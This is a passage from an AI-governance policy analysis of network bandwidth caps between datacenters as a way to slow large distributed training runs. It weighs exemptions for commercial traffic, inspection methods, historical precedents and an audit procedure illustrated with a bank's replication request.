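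Rahman fitted the simulation's main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times larger and to as many as 250 times more copies. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough training data and that every copy finishes on time. Covenant-72B, which appeared after Rahman had built the first version, provides a partial check. That version was too pessimistic about distributed training, at least on compression, because it assumed that developers could compress updates 16-fold, and Covenant-72B was trained with 146-fold compression and little apparent loss of quality.

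### Why Lucid expects a much larger slowdown

Lucid Computing estimates that its proposed limit of 1 gigabit per second for each pod of 72 chips would slow a forbidden training run by a factor of at least 350. Lucid had an AI model do the analysis, using assumptions that mostly favor the developer. The estimate is for training a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size of Fable.

Most of the slowdown occurs because the model doesn't fit in a pod. Training it takes about 480 terabytes of memory, and a pod has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, or 30.5 terabytes including slower memory. One copy of the model must therefore span at least 16 pods, which have to exchange intermediate results for every token over their 1-gigabit links. Lucid's design also sends each message to a random pod, so most messages reach a pod that can't use them.

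A cap between large sites has neither of these effects. A site with 100,000 chips has 39 times the fast memory the model needs, so it can hold a complete copy, and only the updates have to leave the site. Sending 4 bits per parameter every 1,000 seconds would require 240 gigabits per second. The lowest reference cap would slow this run about tenfold, and the middle cap wouldn't slow it.

Lucid's limit has more effect than the lowest cap, even though it is much looser per chip. It allows about 14 megabits per second for each chip, while the lowest cap allows a quarter of a megabit at a site of 100,000 chips. But Lucid's limit applies to traffic between pods in the same building, which a cap between sites does not cover, so the number of chips inside the boundary matters more than the rate.

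Lucid's estimate also depends on its other assumptions. Raising the limit from 1 to 10 gigabits per second per pod would cut the slowdown from 350 times to 35 times. If the operator could defeat the random routing, the slowdown under the 1-gigabit limit might be as low as 25 times.

Recent work also casts doubt on how well small units prevent training. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 computers, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over the internet. Each computer held only one of the model's seven parts. The run was 63 percent as efficient as training on H100s in one place, even though computers joined and left throughout. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi et al., 2026) calculates that chips could stay busy over 97 percent of the time on links of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit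 per second, although quality falls noticeably at the highest compression.

Agora compresses the traffic between parts of the model by a factor of roughly 100, while Lucid's main estimate allows for a factor of 4. With 100-fold compression, Lucid's formula would give a slowdown of about 15 times. But nobody has shown that so much compression works for a model 7,000 times the size of Agora's, and Agora's computers could choose where to send their results. This evidence is a reason to doubt the figure of 350, but it isn't enough to conclude that Lucid's design would fail.

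### Commerce and training at the three caps

The table assumes that each flow has a site's whole allowance to itself. The commercial figures come from the earlier examples, and the AI site has 100,000 chips.

| Use | Bandwidth needed | At 25 gigabits per second | At 1 terabit per second | At 10 terabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distant copy of 100 petabytes, 2% changing daily | 185 gigabits per second | 14% fits | Fits | Fits |
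| Large video and archive site | 1.3 terabits per second | 2% fits | 77% fits | Fits |
| Failover of a text service | 16 to 67 gigabits per second | Uncertain | Fits | Fits |
| Failover of an image-heavy service | 330 to 670 gigabits per second | 4 to 8% fits | Fits | Fits |
| All traffic at an average Meta datacenter | 4 terabits per second | 0.6% fits | 25% fits | Fits |
| Conventional training, 1 trillion parameters | 1.6 terabits per second | 64 times slower | 1.6 times slower | Full speed |
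| Low-communication training, 1 trillion parameters | 4 gigabits per second | Full speed | Full speed | Full speed |

None of the three caps would stop low-communication training, and the lowest would severely damage commerce. A still lower cap wouldn't help. Slowing the last run tenfold would require a cap of 400 megabits per second, which would limit a site to sending 4.3 terabytes a day, about a fifth of the capacity of one large disk. The developer could respond by compressing the updates further, and an exemption for even a small commercial use could leave room for the 4 gigabits per second that the run needs at full speed.

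The answer might be different if low-communication methods failed for the largest models. That is possible, because Covenant-72B has only a fourteenth as many parameters as the trillion-parameter example. A regulator would then only have to deal with conventional training, and could slow the example run tenfold with a cap of 160 gigabits per second. That would leave enough bandwidth for the text service to fail over, but not enough for the image-heavy service to do so or for the 100-petabyte site to keep one distant copy up to date. A cap on AI halls alone might then be worth considering, but a cap on all cloud sites would still cost too much.

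### What a loose cap could still achieve

A cap of 1 terabit per second would substantially slow conventional training of very large models. By the formula, a 6-trillion-parameter model would train 9.6 times more slowly. The cap would have little effect on a 1-trillion-parameter model, because sending 8 bits per parameter instead of 16 would bring the run under the cap. A cap of 10 terabits per second would slow conventional training only above about 6 trillion parameters, if the sites exchange 16 bits per parameter every 10 seconds.

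A cap at either level would mainly push developers toward low-communication methods. This would have some value if those methods produce slightly worse models or take time to set up. Google already has a working system, so any delay would probably be longer for companies that haven't built one.

The added cost of low-communication training could easily be smaller than the commercial loss from a cap. If this kind of training needs 10 percent more computing, a developer with a $1 billion run pays an extra $100 million. In the earlier worked example, one cloud site lost $51 million a year under the middle cap. A provider with 30 such sites would lose about $1.5 billion a year. These figures are assumed, and a cap limited to AI sites would cost commerce much less. A regulator who proposes a loose cap should make the same comparison using measured figures.

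## Choosing exemptions that do not admit training

In the worked example of a cloud site under the middle reference cap, the provider and its customers lose $51 million a year because the cap blocks half a terabit per second of their traffic. A regulator could remove that loss by exempting that much traffic. But a developer could use the same exemption for a training run, so its merit depends on whether an inspector can tell commercial traffic from model updates.

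### Three questions for every exemption

A regulator can ask the same three questions about each proposal:

1. How much commercial loss would the exemption remove?
2. How much bandwidth would it give a training run if the operator misused all of it?
3. What would an inspector have to confirm, and is that possible?

Whether commercial uses could be exempted depends on the cap. All three reference caps already allow the 4 gigabits per second that low-communication training of a trillion-parameter model needs, so an exemption couldn't speed up that run. Exemptions do harm when the cap would otherwise slow training. The previous section's caps of 400 megabits per second for the low-communication run and 160 gigabits per second for a conventional run of the same size would each slow training tenfold. Under those caps, the low-communication run could return to full speed by misusing 3.6 gigabits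 per second of exempt traffic, while the conventional run would need 1.44 terabits per second.

An exemption that limits time or volume is easier to assess by counting exchanges. The low-communication run sends 500 gigabytes every 1,000 seconds, which comes to about 7,800 exchanges in 90 days.

Under any exemption, an inspector first needs to know that the meters cover every link and that nobody has altered the readings. Under the test protocol that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, the operator must vouch for both, ideally with security hardware that backs up the claim cryptographically.

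### Declared purpose

The simplest exemption lets an operator label traffic as, say, replication and not count it toward the cap. It fits all five commercial uses and could remove nearly all of the loss.

Exempting replication could also leave a lot of room for training. Suppose the law exempts 1 terabit per second of replication at each site. That is enough for 250 streams of model updates at 4 gigabits per second, each only 0.4 percent of the exempt flow. Under the 160-gigabit cap, a conventional training run would be ten times slower than normal, but only 1.4 times slower if it used the whole exemption.

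An inspector would have trouble finding that 0.4 percent. The operator's own software sets the labels, so a label shows only what the operator claims. Traffic patterns may not reveal training either. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet with one exchange every 38 minutes, and says developers could probably mask such patterns. It adds that a run split among several cloud providers would be hard to spot unless the providers shared information.

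Automatic classifiers do better, at least when operators aren't trying to fool them. Ansari reports that some have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using power and chip readings as well as network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who try to evade detection. Even without evasion, a 5 percent error rate would be a problem on a busy link. If one of a site's 1,000 separate flows was training, the classifier would wrongly flag about 50 of the others.

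Reading the data would be more reliable, but much of it is encrypted. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* examines devices that copy the traffic on a link so that an inspector can check it later. If the cloud provider encrypts the traffic, it usually holds the keys and can hand them over after the session ends. It can't hand over keys that stay inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that hides data even from the machine's owner. It also never has the keys to backups that a bank encrypts before uploading.

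A tap can record a hash (a short fingerprint) of the data crossing a link, and the operator can keep the data itself in case an inspector asks for it. A matching hash proves that the stored file is the one that crossed the link, but the inspector can't read the file if it is encrypted. The operator must also pay for storage. A link at 1 terabit per second carries 324 petabytes in 30 days, and storing that much costs about $1.3 million a month at an assumed 0.4 cents per gigabyte.

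Supporters of this exemption can reply that a real backup can be restored into a working system, and that a customer could demonstrate this on a sample the inspector picks, without giving up any keys. This would be fairly good evidence coming from a bank, which has no reason to help its cloud provider hide a training run, but much weaker coming from a company like Meta, which owns both the data and the network.

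If nobody can confirm what the exempt traffic is used for, the exemption in effect raises the cap and adds paperwork. Such an exemption makes the most sense for small, valuable flows. The stock exchange in the earlier example needs only 1.6 gigabits per second for its distant copy, so misuse would add 1 percent to a cap of 160 gigabits per second. But under a cap of 400 megabits per second, misuse of the same exemption would cut the slowdown of the low-communication training run from tenfold to twofold.

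### Sites without AI chips

It is easier to check what is in a building than what is in a data stream. A law could exempt traffic between two sites if neither has AI chips, because ordinary processors are far too slow for large training runs. Traffic into or out of AI sites would still count toward the cap, so developers could not use the exemption to get more bandwidth between those sites, even by relaying training updates through a storage site.

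This exemption fits disaster recovery, replication, content distribution and storage tiering, but not inference failover, which needs AI chips at the destination. With the exemption, the video company in the earlier example would avoid its entire loss of $58.5 million a year under the lowest cap if its main site and regional hubs had no AI chips.

Many cloud sites have AI chips, however, and a single rack of them could disqualify every customer at the site from the exemption. The regulator could avoid this by treating the AI hall as a separate site, as with the mixed campus discussed earlier. Cankaya notes that some AI datacenters run storage and management traffic through shared switches and others keep the two apart. Physical separation helps an inspector because a cable's route is stronger evidence than an address inside the data. Providers with shared equipment would have to pay to split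 it.

The inspector would need to confirm that the exempt buildings contain no AI chips and have no unmetered links to buildings that do. Ansari considers physical inspection possible today, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't be continuous. Between visits, the regulator would have to rely on records of where chips are, and Ansari considers such a registry feasible in the near term.

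### One-way copying

Backups, new films and old archives travel mostly in one direction, while sites that train a model together usually have to both send and receive data. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a system in which each site sends pieces of its model to a central synchronizer, which merges them and sends the result back.

A law could therefore exempt the data a site sends but count the data it receives. Under the 160-gigabit cap, a site in a conventional training run could send its updates at any speed, but it would receive the merged updates at 160 gigabits per second, so the run would still be ten times slower than normal. The video company would again avoid its $58.5 million loss, because all its affected traffic leaves the main site. The hubs would need an exemption for the data they receive instead.

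The law should make each site either a sender or a receiver for all of its exempt traffic, since several one-way exemptions could otherwise add up to a two-way connection. This rules out some legitimate transfers, because a site that sends out backups can't use the exemption to get them back after a fire.

Inspection is simple by comparison. The inspector needs a meter for each direction and doesn't have to read the data, so inspection works even if customers encrypt it. Hardware that physically lets data through in only one direction is already on sale.

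A one-way exemption for traffic between AI sites has a serious weakness: it could help developers do kinds of training that don't need equal traffic both ways. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may one day spend most of their computing on running existing models to produce synthetic data to train new models. Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem.

The remedy is to allow exempt copies only to sites without AI chips. A mixed cloud site could then send its customers' backups to a distant storage site without using its allowance, but anything sent from there to an AI site would still count. With that condition, the exemption for one-way copying would mainly be useful to sites that can't qualify for the endpoint exemption because they have AI chips. They could use it for disaster recovery, storage tiering and filling caches.

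### A compulsory wait

A law could exempt files that have waited at least 24 hours before being sent. Delaying the transfer of an old archive by a day costs almost nothing, but a day is a long time between exchanges in a training run. The provider would register a file's hash when the wait began, and a day later a tap on the link would check that the file crossing it had the same hash. This works on encrypted files because the tap only compares hashes.

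If each exchange has to wait a day, a 90-day run can make at most 90 successive exchanges, compared with about 7,800 at intervals of 1,000 seconds or 3,400 at INTELLECT-1's interval of 38 minutes. If updates pass through a central synchronizer and are delayed a day in each direction, the maximum is 45. A developer could have many updates in transit at once, but each would come from a model that was already a day out of date. Google's system tolerates late sites, but its published design overlaps communication with about two training steps, which take seconds or minutes.

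The exemption fits storage tiering best. Under the lowest cap, $29.2 million of the video company's loss came from being unable to move cold data, which could wait for weeks. The exemption would also work for ordinary backups if the customer accepts a copy that is a day older. It would not work for the bank in the disaster recovery example, because at $2 million for each hour of lost records, an extra day would add $48 million to the cost of a disaster.

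Developers might need very few exchanges, though, or only one. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a way to train parts of a model separately and combine them at the end. Every participant starts from the same public model, adds a module called an expert, and trains only that module. The experts then work together in one model without further training, so a compulsory wait would hardly affect this method.

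But *FlexOlmo* extends an already trained model. When the researchers simply let separate copies continue training, the copies drifted too far apart to merge easily. The method is therefore weak evidence that several sites could train a large new model from scratch with a single exchange.

How much a day between exchanges would cost an ordinary low-communication run is uncertain. Rahman calculates a run's overall efficiency by multiplying several factors, including one for compressing updates and one for averaging many copies of the model. The factor for infrequent exchanges is

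**exchange factor = 1 − α × log₁₀(steps between exchanges)**

where α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. At 10 seconds a step, a day is 8,640 steps and the factor is 0.80, so infrequent exchanges alone would cost the run about a fifth of its efficiency. If that were right, a compulsory wait would be a minor nuisance. But the runs Rahman models exchange updates every 2 to 61 steps, so a day is more than 100 times outside that range.

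Two small experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite suggest the real loss could be larger. With 500 steps between exchanges, a model with 150 million parameters did about as well as in conventional training. A model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than in conventional training with 125 steps between exchanges, and worse still with 500. A day's wait would probably hurt training badly, but a regulator should pay for a direct test before relying on such a delay.

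### Checked model files

Inference failover depends on copying each new model to other regions in advance. Copying a 6-terabyte model to 20 regions would take 11 hours under the lowest reference cap, 100 minutes at 160 gigabits per second, and almost 28 days at 400 megabits per second. An exemption for model files would therefore matter little under a loose cap, but providers would struggle under a very strict cap without one.

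Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the files through a server that the verifier trusts. For copies between regions, this could work as follows:

1. The provider uploads the finished model to the trusted server.
2. The server confirms that the file matches a model the regulator has approved.
3. The server sends the file to each region, over a connection that carries nothing else.

They also mention two easier options, averaging the traffic over a longer period or allowing occasional bursts. Neither restricts what kind of data is sent, so a burst large enough for a 6-terabyte model could instead carry twelve 500-gigabyte training updates.

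With a trusted server, the amount of training the exemption would allow depends on how many different files the regulator approves. If it approves one new version a week, a 90-day training run could make at most 13 exchanges between datacenters. The provider could still send each approved version to as many regions as it liked.

The server only has to limit how often the model file changes and make sure that every region gets the same file. It doesn't need to tell a finished model from a half-trained one, which looks much the same because both are large files of numbers. A limit on versions would be awkward for customers with customized models, but many of those are a standard model plus a small file. If 10,000 customers each have a 1-gigabyte file, sending them all takes 53 minutes under the lowest cap, so these files don't need an exemption.

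Companies might also refuse to put their most valuable files on a government's server, so the server could sit in the company's own building, with a second tap that shows the company everything the server sends out. Cankaya proposes this arrangement for network taps, so that each side can check the other.

An exemption for checked content could also cover some content distribution. Customers can get copies of a released film or software patch, so an inspector could get one too and compare its hash with that of the file on the link. Inspectors couldn't do this for private videos or customers' backups, which have no public copy.

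### Emergencies

After a fire or a power failure, a provider may need far more bandwidth than usual for a short time. An emergency exemption would lift the cap on traffic between the failed site and the sites that take over its work, and between those sites and any that hold backups.

A short exemption would help training very little. Eight hours would allow 29 exchanges at intervals of 1,000 seconds, or 0.4 percent of those in a 90-day run, while thirty days would cover a third of the run. But emergencies vary widely in length. The failures described earlier lasted from two hours for Google's global endpoint to about 20 for GPT-5.2 on Microsoft's cloud, and customers in Bahrain spent weeks moving data out of a threatened region. For an evacuation that long, the law could exempt only traffic leaving the threatened region and require most of it to go to sites without AI chips.

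The emergency exemption suits inference failover and recovery after a disaster, but it can't help with data that nobody copied beforehand. In the bank example, the cap added $18 million to the cost of losing a region, of which $10 million came from longer downtime and $8 million from lost records. The exemption could save at most the $10 million for downtime.

Failover may also need more bandwidth than the earlier estimates of 16 to 67 gigabits per second for a text service on 100,000 chips. Cankaya calculates that 256 chips serving a DeepSeek model send out about 0.77 gigabits per second, which scales to about 300 gigabits per second for 100,000 chips. Most of that is formatting, because the service sends each token in its own message of about 250 bytes. A provider could reduce the traffic by putting several tokens in each message, but otherwise text failover would exceed even a 160-gigabit-per-second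 cap.

An inspector would have to confirm that the outage was real, that the exempt traffic involved the affected sites, and that it stopped on time. Confirming the outage first can take too long. A clearing house with two hours to recover, for example, can't wait an hour for an official. The exemption should therefore start as soon as the provider declares an outage, and the inspector should check the claim afterward. A major outage is hard to fake because thousands of customers would know whether their service had failed. A fault that affects only the provider's internal systems is harder for an outsider to confirm, so it should get a shorter exemption.

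### Alternatives to exemptions

Raising the cap for everyone would require no inspection of purpose. A cap of 1.5 terabits per second instead of 1 would remove the $51 million loss in the first example. The trillion-parameter conventional run, which the original cap slowed by a factor of 1.6, would train at almost full speed. A run with 6 trillion parameters would still be 6.4 times slower than normal, down from 9.6 times under the original cap. A higher cap would allow about as much training as an exemption for declared purposes and cost much less to administer. However, the right level is hard to choose, and Ansari found no published analysis of what bandwidth limit would prevent the largest training runs and still permit other large-scale computing.

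A cap only on sites with AI chips would spare most backups, databases and video. It would work much like the endpoint exemption, except that the regulator would have to find the sites with AI chips, rather than operators having to show that their sites have none. Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks as a light burden on everyone else, and bandwidth caps as an extreme one. The rating for bandwidth caps partly reflects how unpopular it would be to slow home internet connections, so it doesn't apply directly to a cap on cloud sites.

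The narrowest version is Lucid Computing's proposed limit on each pod of 72 AI chips. The inspector wouldn't need to read any traffic, and the operator wouldn't need exemptions for ordinary cloud services. But each pod could only answer requests, and web searches and other tools would have to run outside it. Lucid Computing expects this to be fairly easy for text services and much more disruptive for fine-tuning, interactive debugging and work that reads directly from a data store. Nobody has yet built the system or had testers attack it.

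Regulators could instead check what the chips compute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three technical ways to do this for operations that use thousands of AI chips over several months:

- Security features on the chips could record what they run. This gives the clearest view, but regulators may not trust the manufacturer, and operators may have to replace insecure chips.
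- Network taps could copy the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors can look for differences from the declared work. Operators could fit some versions to existing datacenters, but the strongest ones need redesigned hardware.
- Power meters and other sensors could estimate how much computing took place. Inspectors would then rerun parts of the declared work to see whether it accounts for the total.

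Rerunning the work also has drawbacks. According to Lucid Computing, the inspectors need a separate set of chips and access to model weights and users' unencrypted requests. Developers may also have to redesign their software, because AI chips don't always give exactly the same result twice.

These checks could still be cheap compared with a cap. Cankaya estimates that the parts for taps at the edge of a datacenter would cost less than 0.01 percent of what the datacenter costs, those for taps on the links to storage about 0.3 to 0.5 percent, and those for taps between AI chips 0.2 to 1.5 percent. At a $10 billion datacenter, all three would come to roughly $50 million to $200 million, paid once and not counting physical security, whereas the cloud site in the first example lost $51 million every year. Direct checks would also apply to low-communication training, which the reference caps don't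 stop.

They aren't ready, however. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments couldn't verify rules on datacenter computing today but could after five years of serious effort. That forecast already assumes that training across several sites works with little loss, so better low-communication methods wouldn't undermine it. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

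A regulator who wants a cap before then should probably limit it to AI sites and add narrow exemptions for model files and emergencies. The table shows which exemptions would suit each use if the cap has to cover all datacenters. "None" means no bandwidth between AI sites beyond what the cap allows.

| Use | Most suitable exemption | Room for training if misused | What an inspector must confirm |
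|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster recovery: making the copies | Sites without AI chips, or one-way copying to such sites | None | No AI chips at exempt storage sites; every link to an AI site has a meter |
| Disaster recovery: restoring service | Emergency | 29 exchanges in eight hours | The outage was real; the extra traffic stopped on time |
| Replication between ordinary sites | Sites without AI chips | None | No AI chips at either end |
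| Replication at mixed sites | A separate boundary around the AI hall, or a small allowance for a declared purpose | None with the boundary; otherwise the whole allowance | All of the hall's links have meters; for a declared purpose, sample copies restore correctly |
| Content distribution | Sites without AI chips, or checked content for published files | None between ordinary sites; otherwise depends on how often files change | No AI chips at the caches, or hashes that match the published files |
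| Inference failover: copying models | Checked model files | 13 exchanges in 90 days, at one version a week | Each file matches an approved version |
| Inference failover: requests and answers | Emergency; routine text may fit under the cap | 29 exchanges in eight hours | The outage was real; the traffic went to the replacement sites |
| Storage tiering | Sites without AI chips, or a one-day wait | None between ordinary sites; otherwise at most 90 successive exchanges in 90 days | No AI chips at either end, or hashes registered a day earlier |

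## Granting, auditing and withdrawing exemptions

Even a well-chosen exemption can grow until the cap no longer limits much. How much it grows depends on who approves it, when it expires and what the holder has to report. Governments have run comparable exemptions before, with very different results.

### Three earlier exemptions

Farmers used the gas methyl bromide to kill pests in soil. It damages the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol required industrialized countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. The treaty's exceptions for critical uses and for quarantine had very different results.

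Each critical use needed approval for a specific amount and year. In the United States, users applied to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the government submitted a request to the other treaty members, and the EPA issued a rule once they had agreed. Each round took up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. A country had to show that users had no feasible alternative, that existing stocks couldn't meet the need, and that it was working on substitutes. The treaty's expert panel, TEAP, reviewed every request. Its *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) shows that approvals for industrialized countries fell from 16,050 tonnes for 2005 to less than 4 tonnes for 2024. The last request came in 2025 (TEAP, 2026).

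This fall came mainly from countries asking for less each year, probably because every approval expired and the next request had to prove the need again. Some users also had old stocks. US companies held almost 13,000 tonnes in 2004, more than the 9,553 tonnes that the members approved for the United States for 2005. Refusals explain little of the fall. The members approved 86 percent of the amount requested for 2005, and EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* puts the share approved for the United States at about 90 percent.

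The exception for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which kills pests in traded goods, has no limit and needs no approval from the other members. Countries still used about 8,000 tonnes this way in 2024, roughly 2,000 times the amount approved for critical uses. TEAP accepts that some quarantine uses may need the gas for a long time, but says several alternatives work at least as well for pre-shipment treatment. It also describes reporting errors and confusion over what qualifies. The United States is the only country that counts soil treatment for nursery plants as quarantine. Other countries treated it as a controlled use and phased it out.

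Under the EU's 2015 net neutrality regulation, internet providers must generally treat all traffic equally, but may offer "specialised services" that need a guaranteed quality, such as television over a broadband line. The network must have enough capacity for these services on top of ordinary internet access, and they must not replace that access or make it worse. Providers judge for themselves whether a service qualifies, without applying for approval, and national regulators check afterward. ComReg's *Implementation of EU Open Internet Access Regulations in Ireland* (2025) mentions specialist staff for this work. The regulation doesn't require anyone to publish the volume of specialised traffic, so it is hard to tell whether use of the exception has grown. Which services qualify is still under discussion. Digital Watch's *BEREC to present Digital Networks Act assessment* mentions a 2026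 consultation by EU regulators on network slicing, which reserves part of a mobile network for particular services.

Western controls on fiber-optic exports are the closest precedent in subject matter. COCOM, a group of 17 Western-aligned countries, restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Its shorter list of restricted goods, from May 1991, still barred the most advanced fiber systems, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. to Ease High-Tech Ban Against Soviets*. US intelligence agencies objected to fiber exports because fiber would make eavesdropping harder, according to the US government text *Allies Ease Curbs on Fiber Optics to Ex-Soviet States* (1992). In June 1992, COCOM allowed the former Soviet republics to buy fiber-optic telephone equipment, subject to case-by-case approval, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

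Accounts from the time describe the permitted speeds and routes but give no sales volumes. Tech Monitor reported a US proposal to allow medium-capacity links between the republics, and high-speed links to the outside world, while keeping restrictions near military and nuclear sites. All 17 members had to approve a change to the rules, which helped keep exceptions narrow, but individual governments had discretion over some sales. Tech Monitor noted that the rules might bar an overland cable from the American company US West but allow an undersea one that was thought easier to tap. US computer makers worried that European and Japanese rivals would benefit.

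The methyl bromide case is the best guide for a link cap. It suggests that every exemption, including any for replication or backup, should have a fixed quantity and an expiry date. The EU case is a reason to require volume reports from the start.

### Meta's contracts as a template

Meta already grants its own services entitlements to fixed amounts of bandwidth for fixed periods. Each entitlement specifies the service, its priority class, the region, the rate and the period. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, the advertising service may send 1 terabit per second of class A traffic from region M between two dates.

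Meta's network team forecasts each service's bandwidth needs about every three months, because that is how often other teams plan large changes. It starts with past traffic and adjusts for known plans, such as a new region. It then checks how much bandwidth would remain if cables failed, and approves what the network can support. The network team is responsible if traffic within the agreed rate doesn't get through, and the service is responsible if it exceeds that rate.

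Software on every server enforces the contract. It adds up the service's traffic across all its servers and marks the excess. If a service may send 5 terabits per second and sends 6, the software marks a sixth of the traffic. When a link is congested, switches drop marked traffic first.

A simpler version of the calculation failed in simulations of a service that tried to send 10 terabits per second but was entitled to only 5. When the switches dropped all the marked traffic, the software measured only 5 terabits per second and stopped marking, so traffic jumped back to 10. Meta's current method takes account of how much traffic it marked last time, and traffic settles at 5. A provider using the simpler version could repeatedly breach a legal cap by accident, so a regulator should require a test of the software before an exemption starts.

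### When the operator is the party being checked

Meta's system relies on the people who run the network wanting to limit its use. A provider under a legal cap has the opposite incentive, so several parts of the system would have to change.

The most important difference is that Meta lets excess traffic through whenever a link has room. A provider that had to cut its traffic to meet a cap would have plenty of idle fiber, so its links would rarely be congested and the marks would have little effect. At the edge of each site, the provider would need a switch that limits ordinary traffic to the cap and exempt traffic to its quota, even when fiber is idle.

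The regulator also needs its own measurements. At Meta, services choose their own priority labels, and Meta's software counts the traffic on Meta's servers. Under an exemption, the provider could keep using that software for daily operations, but the official reading should come from a sealed meter at the site edge. The regulator would then compare the two readings.

A provider needs to apply for a separate exemption for each new use. Otherwise, if it added a new AI cluster's demand to that of an existing service, as Meta does, an exemption for copying databases could gradually come to cover training.

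Finally, someone other than the provider has to check the request. Meta's network team has a reason to refuse a service's request, because bandwidth it promises to one service isn't available to another. But a cloud provider and its customer would both gain from a larger exemption, so the regulator needs evidence from the customer's own records and advice from engineers who disclose their financial interests, as the methyl bromide reviewers must.

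Under a treaty between rival countries, a government might likewise approve anything its own companies request. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China on an executive council, have a technical body coordinate restrictions and verification, and support each country's independent checks. The methyl bromide procedure would work well for exemptions, with governments submitting requests, experts reviewing them and the members deciding.

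### The procedure in order

1. The provider applies for one use by one customer, or by a group of customers with similar needs. It explains why compression, scheduling and other workarounds aren't enough.
2. The regulator sets a baseline from at least 90 days of meter readings and storage records. An application for a new service uses records from a similar one until it has its own.
3. The regulator calculates a quota from the customer's need. Past traffic is only a check, because a quota based on it would reward providers that had wasted bandwidth.
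4. The exemption expires after a year. The provider can ask for a change each quarter, but has to prove the need again to renew.
5. Meters record exempt and ordinary traffic separately, in each direction. Unused quota doesn't carry over, so nobody can build up a stock.
6. The regulator audits a random sample of exemptions every year, and any exemption whose traffic looks wrong.
7. In an emergency, the provider may exceed its quota immediately, up to a limit set in advance, and must justify it afterward.
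8. The regulator reduces or withdraws an exemption if the need has gone, the reports are false or the provider refuses an inspection.

### A bank's provider asks for 2 terabits per second

Suppose the cap is 1 terabit per second per site, a cloud site in Frankfurt already uses all of it, and the provider applies for another 2 terabits per second to copy a bank's records to Dublin and Stockholm.

The application contains:

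- the bank's recovery plan, which gives the number of copies and how old each may be, signed by the bank;
- 90 days of storage records, showing how much data the bank held and how much changed each hour;
- meter readings for the same 90 days;
- the street addresses of the three sites, a map of their links and an inspector's report on AI chips;
- a list of the workarounds the provider has tried, with results.

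The provider based its request on the busiest day of the year, when 5 percent of the bank's 60 petabytes changed. On an average day, according to the storage records, 2 percent changes. Under the recovery plan, only a tenth of the changes, mainly payments, have to reach the other site within seconds, and the rest can wait up to two days.

| Step | Provider's request | Regulator's calculation |
|---|---|---|
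| Data that changes each day | 3 petabytes | 1.2 petabytes |
| Average rate for one copy | 278 gigabits per second | 111 gigabits per second |
| Copies sent from Frankfurt | 2 | 1, which Dublin forwards to Stockholm |
| Allowance for the busiest hour | 2.4 times the average, for all data | 2.4 times the average, for urgent data only |
| Rate before spare capacity | 1,333 gigabits per second | 127 gigabits per second |
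| Rate with 50 percent spare | 2,000 gigabits per second | 190 gigabits per second |

The regulator grants 190 gigabits per second, less than a tenth of the request. At that rate, payments still arrive on time on the busiest day. The rest of the data falls about 0.95 petabytes behind and takes a little over a day to catch up, a delay the recovery plan allows. Dublin needs a matching exemption to forward the data, unless it has room under its own cap.

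The smaller quota also limits misuse. Conventional training of a trillion-parameter model needs 1.6 terabits per second, so the requested exemption could have carried it at full speed. At 190 gigabits per second, the same run would take more than eight times as long.

The permit has Meta's five fields, but it names both ends of the link, because the risk depends on where the data goes:

- **Service:** copies of this bank's records, and nothing else.
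- **Priority:** payments first; other data within two days.
- **Sites:** from the Frankfurt address to the Dublin address, with any AI hall at either site outside the exemption and separately metered.
- **Rate:** 190 gigabits per second, averaged over an hour.
- **Period:** one year, with a report every quarter.

The provider would need a separate permit to create a new copy. Sending all 60 petabytes would take 2.8 days at 2 terabits per second, so the provider's original figure might be reasonable for a three-day permit between sites without AI chips.

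### Signs that would prompt an audit

Six months later, the bank's stored data has grown by 10 percent, to 66 petabytes, but its average exempt traffic has grown by 60 percent, from 111 to 178 gigabits per second. The provider is still within its quota, so an audit that checked only the quota would miss this discrepancy. If traffic had grown in line with the stored data, it would be about 122 gigabits per second. The extra 56 gigabits per second would be enough for 14 low-communication training runs of trillion-parameter models, at 4 gigabits per second each.

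The extra traffic may have an innocent explanation. The bank may be changing the same records more often, or it may have started encrypting data before the provider can compress it. Forecasts made in good faith can also be far off. Ahuja and colleagues report a forecast error below 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 2, for most Meta services, and an error of 0.4 can mean that traffic was 50 percent above the forecast. The bank's traffic is 46 percent above the level its stored data suggests. The first step should therefore be to ask the bank for an explanation, and then to audit it if its records don't support that explanation.

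Other signs would strengthen the case:

- Dublin sends almost as much back to Frankfurt as it receives, although confirmations of database changes are small.
- Traffic stays just as high on weekends and bank holidays.
- The data that arrives in Dublin is much more than the data written to the bank's storage there.
- Large bursts of equal size leave at regular intervals, with no matching job in the bank's schedule.
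- The sealed meter records more exempt traffic than the provider's servers report.

None of these proves that anyone is training a model. In an audit, the inspector would choose several hours without warning, compare the bank's change logs with the meter readings for those hours, and ask the bank to restore a sample of the data that arrived. The inspector would also trace the cables at both sites. Scher and colleagues propose interviews and whistleblower protections for checking restrictions on AI research. These could also help here, since engineers would know if a replication link was carrying something else.

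### Emergencies and withdrawal

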